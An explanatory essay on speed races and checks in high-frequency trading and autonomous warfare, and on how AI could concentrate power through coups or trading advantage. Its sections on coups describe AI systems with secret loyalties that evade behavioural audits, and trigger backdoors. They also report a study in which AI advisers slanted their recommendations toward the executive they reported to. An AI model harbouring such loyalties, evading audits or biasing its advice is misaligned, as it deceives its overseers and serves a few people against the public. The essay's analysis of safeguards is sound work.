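The results depend on the strong assumptions that every precaution slows a team down, that there is one race with one winner, and that a loser's carelessness hurts nobody. But Knight Capital's missing checks ruined Knight itself, which gives other brokers a reason to keep theirs whatever their rivals do. The model also doesn't allow e above 1, but a country fighting for its survival may think defeat worse than almost any accident.

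### Races decided in millionths of a second

In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) measure what the race for speed in finance costs, and blame the race on exchanges handling orders one at a time as they arrive. Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 shares at £10.00 when public news makes them worth £10.02. The market maker tries to cancel the offer while other firms try to buy, and whoever's message arrives first gains or saves £20, even if they all saw the news at the same instant. Market makers know they will lose some of these races, so they charge everyone slightly more. Firms also pay for microwave links, undersea cables and buildings next to exchanges so that their messages arrive slightly sooner.

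Ordinary market data records only the winners of these races. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) identified the losers from some 2.2 billion messages to and from the London Stock Exchange over 43 trading days in 2015, which included failed attempts to buy or cancel. Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about 537 races a day, or roughly one a minute. Most often, the winner beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). An expert drone pilot takes about 220 milliseconds to react, more than 20,000 times as long. In about 4 per cent of races, the winner's message arrived second but won because of small random delays in the exchange's computers.

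Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82 per cent of the races. An average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost investors about 0.5 basis points, or £5 on a trade of £100,000, which adds up to about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in share markets worldwide. The world figure is a rough extrapolation from nine weeks of trading in London, and other reasonable definitions of a race gave totals from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. Aquilina and colleagues say that ordinary households need not worry about this cost, but that it is significant for large investors.

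These figures measure wasted money and don't show that firms gave up safety checks to go faster. Firms do have a motive, because a 10-microsecond check would be enough to lose many races. But some checks apply to everyone. The exchange runs its own risk checks on every message after it arrives, so no firm has a reason to skip them, and the American market access rule binds every broker. Firms can still compete to make their own checks faster.

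### Batch auctions

Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and hold an auction at fixed intervals, such as every tenth of a second, and execute all the trades in each auction at one price. In the example above, the market maker would usually have time to cancel. If it failed to, two firms that each wanted the 1,000 shares would bid against each other until the price reached £10.02, and neither would profit from the news. A lead of 10 microseconds would matter only if the news came in the last ten-thousandth of the interval.

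A tenth of a second is still too short for a person to step in, but it is long enough for an automatic check. Firms would go on competing, mostly on price. Armstrong and colleagues similarly suggest steering research towards approaches in which taking risks brings little advantage.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that designs that eliminate these races would reduce the gap between buying and selling prices, a measure of investors' trading costs, by 17 per cent. The few firms that win most of the races have good reason to oppose the change. But an exchange can impose it on everyone who trades there, whereas a market maker that slowed down alone would only lose more races.

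### The argument for a flash war

A flash war is a hypothetical rapid escalation caused by opposing automated military systems reacting to each other. Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has done much to spread the idea. In a 2018 *Foreign Policy* article, excerpted by his think tank, CNAS (2018), he compares a flash war to a flash crash and points out that battlefields have no circuit breakers. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he described thousands of drones on each side while commanders watch like coaches on the sidelines, able to change the general plan but too slow to intervene. He thought this might be several decades away.

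*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) describes a crisis in which two countries place swarms of armed drones close together. Each side's software has a fraction of a second to respond to signs of an attack, and if it waits, it may lose the swarm. Sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could make one swarm fire, and the other would fire back. The governments could not test this in advance, because neither would let the other practise against its real software.

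Altmann and Sauer's evidence comes mostly from outside war. In 2011 the pricing programs of two Amazon sellers reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody bought it, and one of the sellers eventually stepped in. During the Cold War, people had time to recognise false alarms because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. These cases show that programs can drive each other to absurd results and that extra minutes can prevent a disaster, but nobody has seen two armies' machines start a war this way. The argument also applies only if both sides have such weapons, as Altmann and Sauer acknowledge.

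They also argue that cheap drone swarms would encourage deliberate attacks, partly because a government risks fewer of its own soldiers. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a RAND dissertation finished in 2023, used a mathematical model of two major powers in conflict over a third country. It concluded that autonomous weapons may make war more likely by improving the chance of success, lowering the cost or increasing the political benefits, though none of these effects is guaranteed. It also found that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for an intervention in an imagined scenario. This is some evidence against the political part of the argument, though it comes from only one scenario.

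### RAND's war game

The most detailed test so far is a war game in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research organisation RAND. In the game, China faced the United States and its allies in a future East Asia where all of them had large automated forces. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, describes the players' moves.

In the game, Japan and the United States held an exercise near disputed islands with their ships' missile defences set to fire without approval, and China only watched. China's AI then sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans and failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. After China also shot down unmanned aircraft that were hunting its submarines, the allies sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths.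 China fired missiles at both fleets, which withdrew with casualties, and then declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers next.

RAND reports that the speed of the autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. In the Foundation's account, though, much of the trouble had slower causes. The Americans could not work out what the machine-planned blockade was for, and China may have thought it risked little by attacking a ship and aircraft with nobody on board. The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. A government could therefore remove a check to impress its enemy, even when it didn't need the extra speed.

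China let machines make many decisions but kept people on board its vessels, while the allies kept people in charge and sent machines into danger. RAND judged the allied approach less likely to cause escalation, but it left the initiative to China. This is the danger in the race model, where the more cautious side can lose ground to its rival. However, this was only one game, and different players might have produced a different outcome.

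Later games have used AI as players. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) puts AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and concludes that the source of AI escalation is not yet known.

### What jamming does to the pilot's role

The war in Ukraine is better evidence, because armies there use the technology in combat every day. Drones now account for over 95 per cent of strikes, according to Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister (quoted in Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). But people fly most of these drones by remote control, so the figure doesn't measure how many strikes are autonomous.

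Jamming is a major reason to automate drones, because it can cut the radio link to the pilot, often in the last stretch before the target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software that recognises targets and steers the final approach. Ukrainian firms can fit it to many kinds of drone. According to The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*, CSIS found no system on the Ukrainian battlefield that finds, selects and attacks targets by itself.

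The Decoder reports that, according to CSIS, automatic guidance raises drones' hit rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army that refused it would need 3.5 to 8 times as many drones for the same number of hits. That is a powerful incentive to use it, even if the true gain is smaller. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and manufacturers want to sell the software. A drone pilot told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit had tested was "still raw, unfinished tech" and bad at following moving vehicles.

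If a person chooses the target and the software only finishes the flight, the main check lost is the pilot's chance to call off the attack in its last seconds, for example if a child runs into view after the link has gone. The check on the choice of target can weaken too. A speaker quoted in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, a Radio Svoboda report by Мартищенко, praised AI that picks out a target from a kilometre away, when the operator may not see it. An operator who can't see the target can hardly tell whether the software has found a tank or a tractor.

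Sources disagree about how far this has gone. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a June 2026 report that Ukrainian forces had tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024, and that these killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. The report is unconfirmed and conflicts with the CSIS finding, but researchers who relied on interviews could easily have missed a secret trial. In September, the Ukrainian news agency УНН wrote in *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026) that the technology still could not fully replace the operator.

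McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, expects competition to push the two armies further toward full autonomy. That seems likely as long as jamming continues, since each side can see what works for the other. But Harvard's Belfer Center reports that autonomous systems became less effective in Ukraine from late summer 2024 as defences improved. An army may give up a check for an advantage that its enemy soon cancels, and then struggle to restore the check without falling behind.

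### American and Chinese programmes

The Belfer Center also warns that Replicator, an American programme to field large numbers of cheap autonomous systems, will make the United States and China more suspicious of each other and may start an arms race. The Center thinks such a race could favour China, which makes commercial drones more cheaply and on a larger scale. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

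Scharre doubts that "arms race" is the right name for this. He points out that AI accounts for only about 1 per cent of the American defence budget, according to his interviewer Rodriguez's summary of their conversation. Scharre thinks militaries are competing over which can adopt the technology better. The small budget is a fair objection to claims of runaway spending, but it gives less reassurance that militaries will keep their checks, because removing an approval step costs almost nothing.

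These programmes are good evidence that both countries want more autonomous weapons, but poor evidence that either has dropped a check because of the other. To show that rivalry was weakening the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, researchers would need to know how often officials waived its reviews or shortened its tests, and why.

### Where the comparison with markets fails

An exchange can halt trading, cancel trades afterwards and change the rules for everyone. Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics has no such authority. Both sides must agree to pause a war, and nobody can reverse a death the way exchanges cancelled trades after the Flash Crash.

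But trading firms can run many safeguards without the exchange, such as limits and kill switches. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law wants armies to learn from the reforms that followed the crash, and the firm-level ones are the easiest to copy. An army could limit how many shots a drone may fire before a person must reauthorize it, or make a swarm withdraw if it loses contact during a crisis. But while a limit protects a firm's money, it may lose an army a battle, so commanders will be tempted to set it high.

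Commanders have strong reasons of their own to keep control. Altmann and Sauer note that automated weapons could kill friendly troops faster than anyone could stop them, which encourages armies to keep people involved. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that militaries want weapons that work, and that leaders want to decide for themselves whether a conflict escalates. According to Breaking Defense (2024), experts in a war game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution thought America and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and unmanned ships even if China refused or cheated, because the rules would still make accidents and unwanted escalation less likely. The race model leaves out safety measures like these that help the side that adopts them.

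This restraint should be strongest for nuclear weapons. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people should keep control over them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a country will take fewer risks with AI if it is confident that it could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Countries that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be more tempted to automate, just as a team that knows it is weak takes the biggest risks in the race model. The article concedes there is very little evidence yet about what nuclear powers will do.

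Rivals can also create partial substitutes for a common operator. The article suggests an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. Altmann and Sauer would prefer a ban on autonomous weapons, but they also propose that each weapon carry a secure recorder of its sensor data and its operators' commands, which outside investigators could examine after a suspicious attack. A recorder could make it harder for a government to secretly remove a person from the decision, though it could not stop a flash war.

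Commanders' own reasons for caution protect civilians much less, because a drone that kills a farmer by mistake does little harm to its own army and will not start a nuclear war. Competition is also a weak excuse for some of the worst failures. The targeting campaigns in Gaza and Iran, including the strike on Minab, moved very fast against much weaker opponents, and no enemy machine forced officers to skip their checks. A commander who gives up a check only to get through a target list faster lacks the good reason that a Patriot crew has to rely on automation when a missile seems to be coming.

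## How much power such systems could give a small group

Soldiers, police and officials are also a check, because a leader who wants to break the law needs enough of them to go along. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Staff and citizens obstructed the troops, many of whom did little to stop them, and lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon the following April, credited the quick vote partly to the soldiers' passive conduct. Armed drones would not have held back as those soldiers did. The most extreme claims about misuse are that such machines could let a few people seize a state, or that the best trading programs could let a few people dominate an economy.

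### A coup without soldiers

The fullest version of the political claim is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI. The report starts from the premise that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If machines could do all this work, a ruler would no longer need anyone's consent.

Leaders might make the machines openly loyal to themselves. A head of state is often the lawful commander of the armed forces, so asking for military robots that obey the head of state could sound reasonable, especially in a crisis. Someone might instead build in a hidden loyalty, so that a system passes its tests and appears to serve the army while working for somebody else. Forethought thinks the heads of AI companies are best placed to do that. A few insiders might also keep the most capable AI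 for themselves and use it for strategy, hacking and weapons design against people with weaker systems. One of these dangers can make another more likely, since a workforce of AI systems loyal to a company's chief could build hidden loyalties into later systems without any employee knowing.

A small group plotting a coup would not have to automate a whole army. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. But its argument is about AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategic planning, and it said in April 2025 that the systems of the time were far from that level.

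*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post for Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. The estimate rests largely on gut feeling, so the exact number means less than the breakdown. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes through the leader of an AI company add up to only about 8 per cent, mainly because a company would have to get past its own government.

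### What narrow systems could supply

Narrow systems could supply some of the force a small group needs to take over a state. An autonomous weapon obeys whoever commands it, and AI already beats trained pilots in simulated dogfights. But the group would also have to hold ground, deal with crowds and bargain with undecided people, and no narrow system does those jobs. Steckler (2026), a former U.S. Army company commander, writes in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that even today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots and need crews to switch them on, load them and launch them.

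Even partial automation is a reason for concern, because a plot that needs fewer people could be much easier to keep secret. Suppose everyone in a plot has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. A plot of 200 people then has about a 2 per cent chance of staying secret (0.98²⁰⁰), while a plot of 20 has about a 67 per cent chance. Real people influence each other, so the true figures would differ.

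Rulers can also use narrow systems to monitor the people they still need. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust that compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. *The Disruptive Politics of AI* (Feldstein and Joshi, 2026) accepts that AI gives autocrats scale, speed and efficiency, but argues that it can also work against them by helping activists organise and making corruption harder to hide.

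A narrow system could also have a simple hidden loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) say in *AI Integrity* that basic backdoors, which make a model misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, are already feasible, and that a military system could have one. But they thought current models lacked the intelligence and awareness to scheme for a master across many kinds of situations.

General AI would have to do the rest, such as planning the takeover, designing new weapons in secret and running the ministries afterwards. It would also have to replace the staff of an AI company, a step that is further along than most of the others. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents write over 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its products and systems, and that they led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026,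 up from under 1 per cent in February. People still make the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues worry about AI escaping control, but having fewer employees would also make it easier for an executive to tamper with a model unnoticed.

Gunitsky objects that a ruler who replaces his subordinates with machines comes to depend on the engineers who maintain them. The engineers decide which threats the system flags, and they could delay a warning at a critical moment without the ruler noticing. Most autocracies would also have to rent advanced AI from foreign companies. These dependencies limit a dictator's power, but they protect his rivals more than the public, because engineers who can withhold warnings from a ruler might also choose his successor.

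### Loyalty that nobody planted

An AI adviser may favour whoever it reports to even if nobody has tampered with it. So and Imas (2026), in *Loyalty Capture*, asked eight models whether a fictional company should cut an investment. The researchers told some models that they reported to the chief executive and others that they reported to the board or an outside auditor, and told all of them to be objective. In half the trials, forecast earnings fell just short of the target for the chief executive's bonus. That shortfall raised the recommended cut by 8.1 per cent of the budget when the models reported to the chief executive, and by 4.3 per cent when they reported to the auditor.

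The difference of 3.8 points is small and could be chance. A follow-up in which the models always reported to the chief executive is more convincing. There, the shortfall raised the cut by 12.2 points when the bonus was the chief executive's and by 4.2 when it was a colleague's. Only five of the eight models clearly responded to the bonus, and several were already old when the paper came out. Advising on a budget is also very different from helping with a coup. Still, if a government's AI adviser has a bias like this, an auditor looking for signs of tampering would find none.

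### Four safeguards and their weak points

Forethought wants independent auditors to check models for hidden loyalties. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, reports that people can already train secret loyalties into openly available models and that these loyalties evade audits based only on the model's behaviour. Forethought therefore wants auditors to see the model's internal workings, training data and training code. Even then, a company far ahead of everyone else might hide a loyalty that the auditors' weaker tools cannot find. Developers can also take a digital fingerprint of a finished model and check later that nobody has altered it, but this cannot detect tampering during training.

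A post on the forum LessWrong, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, is more hopeful. A secretly loyal model has to be loyal to somebody, so auditors can test its attitude to each of the roughly 25 people who the post says deserve a high-priority check. The post also expects a plotter to use AI researchers for the technical work, which would leave a record of the instructions. But somebody independent has to keep and read those records. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50.

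Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for one company to control an army's machines. Suppose three suppliers each have a 10 per cent chance of hiding a loyalty in their weapons. If the risks are independent, the chance that all three do so is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single supplier. So the army gains only if no supplier's share is large enough for a coup. It gains much less if all three suppliers use the same AI model to write their software, because one hidden loyalty could then reach every weapon. The LessWrong post recommends having models from different companies check each other's work, but says it is more likely than not that one company will pull so far ahead that no equal is left to check it.

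Sharing access to the most capable AI helps guard against a monopoly, though it also gives more people the chance to misuse it. Forethought would share strategic advice widely and restrict military and hacking abilities to several closely monitored bodies, including legislators from all the main parties. A government can quickly cut off shared access. Gunitsky recalls that in June 2026 an American export order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company shut the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Whatever the reasons for that order, a president who wanted to limit access to a few loyal officials could also cite national security.

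The last proposal is that AI systems should follow the law and refuse orders to take part in a coup. But in a constitutional crisis, the president and the legislature may both claim to be acting lawfully, and Forethought admits that nobody knows what an AI system should do in that case. A contract for "all lawful uses", which the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, doesn't specify who decides what is lawful. The rule is even less useful for narrow weapons, because a small network that steers a drone has no information about constitutions and so cannot recognise an illegal order.

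For those weapons, the safeguard has to be in the chain of command. Forethought suggests either dividing the machines among many officers or requiring several people to approve any order to a large group of them, along with a simple off-switch that does not rely on the AI. These are probably its most useful ideas for the near future, because they work even if the machine understands very little. However, they also slow an army down, and whoever holds the off-switch can disarm that army.

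A leader could remove any of these protections. Forethought replies that some are hard for one person to remove, and that many people would seize power only if the opportunity came without their seeking it. This is plausible for a company executive but less reassuring about a head of government, who may appoint the people who run the audits and can weaken the rules gradually.

### Slow armies and nervous officers

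*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, with people and organisations staying in control. Its evidence is strongest where mistakes can do serious harm. Of about 50 software applications that predict people's behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime, most still used decades-old statistical methods. Self-driving cars took more than 20 years to develop because it was too dangerous to let them learn through trial and error that could cause crashes.

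Armies have also been slow to adopt new technology. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s. Steckler's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that the armed forces would have to overcome to adopt AI quickly. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million of equipment, and says that AI agents could have disabled almost none of it even if they had controlled the internet and the power grid.

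Slow adoption of AI across an army as a whole is only partly reassuring, because a coup needs only a few units, and those can adopt it much faster than the rest. War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, warns that AI may stay confined to a handful of American military offices, but it also reports a campaign of 13,000 strikes in 38 days and a claim by Project Maven that it can now handle 5,000 targets a day.

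Steckler argues against the idea that rogue AI could overthrow governments, and the essay mostly argues against the idea that AI will escape human control. Neither argument addresses the fear of a coup by people. A president doesn't have to hack an army that already follows presidential orders, and keeping AI under human control doesn't help if the people in control are the ones plotting the coup.

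Historical evidence suggests a different obstacle, which is that coup plotters need other officers to expect them to win. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), a study of military coups, treats them as coordination games, in which each officer's best choice depends on what the others do. Most officers want to avoid fighting their colleagues and to end up on the winning side. If an officer gains as much from backing the winner as he loses from backing the loser, he will join a coup whenever he thinks its chance of success is above one half. When everyone expects a coup to succeed, everyone joins and it does, but a coup that everyone expects to fail will collapse, however many tanks it started with.

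In February 1981, rebels stormed the Spanish parliament and a general put tanks on the streets of Valencia. King Juan Carlos telephoned commanders around the country and then appeared on television in uniform to oppose the coup, which was over by the next day.

Machines would not have changed sides after the broadcast, so a force of loyal drones could keep going after its human allies had given up. But officers, police and civil servants would still be guessing what the others would do, and a small automated force might not convince them that it would win. Forethought warns, however, that if all the officers took advice from one AI system, whoever controlled it could persuade them that resistance was hopeless. This would depend more on the officers' trust in the system than on armed robots, which is another reason to use several suppliers.

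With the systems in service in late 2026, someone who already commands part of an army would need fewer willing helpers. This is a more realistic danger than a few people replacing an army, which these systems do not make possible.

### Thirty years of beating the market

In finance, a small group has already used a trading system that outperformed nearly all other investors for decades. Renaissance Technologies, founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, runs a fund called Medallion that trades on small regularities in prices. According to Gregory Zuckerman's *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Medallion earned an average of 66 per cent a year before fees and 39 per cent after fees from 1988 to 2018. Its trading profits came to more than $100 billion.

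A trading program that is barely more accurate than chance can profit reliably if it makes enough independent bets. Zuckerman quotes Robert Mercer, a former co-chief executive of Renaissance Technologies, as saying that the firm was right on about 50.75 per cent of its trades. If a program with that record made 10,000 independent bets of one dollar each, it would gain $150 on average, with a standard deviation of about $100, and would make money about 93 per cent of the time. With 100,000 bets, it would almost never lose money overall.

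Renaissance kept Medallion at around $10 billion, paid out the profits, and closed the fund to almost everyone except its own staff. If $10 billion had instead grown at 66 per cent a year for 20 years, it would have become about $250 trillion, more than all the world's listed companies are worth. The firm's funds for outsiders can hold more money because they trade more slowly, but they have performed much worse. In 2020 Medallion gained about 76 per cent, while the main stock fund for outsiders lost about a fifth.

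### Why a bigger trade can earn less

A fund's own buying raises the price it pays. Traders usually estimate this price impact with the square-root rule:

price change = Y × σ × √(Q / V)

Here Q is the size of the trade, V is the normal daily volume, σ is the typical daily price movement, and Y is a constant usually close to 1. A trade four times as large moves the price twice as far. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the square root applies to every stock in every country. *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (2024) examined the whole Tokyo stock exchange and found strong evidence that it does.

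Suppose a program correctly calculates that a share is worth 0.4 per cent more than its price. The share normally moves 2 per cent a day, investors trade $250 million of it a day, and Y is 1. The price climbs as the program buys, so under this rule the average extra cost is two-thirds of the final price change. The table leaves out the cost of selling the shares later.

| Size of trade | Final rise in price | Average extra cost | Profit |
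|---|---|---|---|
| $2.5 million | 0.20% | 0.13% | $6,700 |
| $5.6 million | 0.30% | 0.20% | $11,300 |
| $10 million | 0.40% | 0.27% | $13,300 |
| $22.5 million | 0.60% | 0.40% | $0 |
| $40 million | 0.80% | 0.53% | −$53,300 |

The profit is highest when the program has bought $10 million of shares, because by then it has pushed the price up to what a share is worth. Every share after that costs more than it is worth, and at $22.5 million the profit is gone. A fund with ten times as much money could therefore make no more from this opportunity.

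A better forecast raises the limit. If the program found a share priced 0.8 per cent too low, the best trade would be $40 million and the profit about $107,000, eight times as much. But large pricing errors are rarer, and rivals are looking for them too. A superior program can find more opportunities in more markets, but how much it earns from each depends on how much other people trade. So a trading advantage can make a few people extremely rich without making them the owners of everything.

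The rule restrains manipulation much less. An honest buyer treats price impact as a cost, but a trader with a larger bet elsewhere may want to move the price. India's regulator alleges that Jane Street traded bank shares for this purpose.

### What a trading fortune can still do

Medallion's profits averaged a little over $3 billion a year, about 0.01 per cent of current annual US output. In Forethought's scenario for economic dominance, a company uses general AI to replace its own workers, raises trillions of dollars and builds factories full of robots, none of which a trading program can do.

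A superhuman trading system can help to destabilise a market. In August 2007 many quantitative funds, which trade on mathematical models, lost heavily within a few days even though the market as a whole moved little. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo suggested that one or more large funds had sold in a hurry, which caused losses at other funds with similar holdings and made them sell too. Borrowing makes this worse, because a fund that has borrowed most of its money may have to sell after a fairly small loss.

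Trading profits also come largely from other investors. Some of that money pays for a service, since a fund makes the market work better when it corrects wrong prices or buys when others need to sell. But the losers include pension savers, who cannot invest in a fund like Medallion to recover some of the money. Taxpayers may lose too. In 2014, U.S. Senate investigators estimated that Renaissance had used a type of option to avoid more than $6 billion in tax by presenting short-term trading gains as long-term ones. Current and former executives later agreed to a settlement that the Wall Street Journal put at as much as $7 billion.

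The gains can also buy political influence. Mercer and his daughter Rebekah were among the most important donors behind Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, while Simons gave tens of millions of dollars to Democrats over the years. Their donations partly offset each other, but only because the two men happened to disagree. In 2017 Mercer announced that he would step down as co-chief executive. According to Zuckerman, Simons had asked him to, fearing that anger over Mercer's politics was hurting morale and would make hiring harder.
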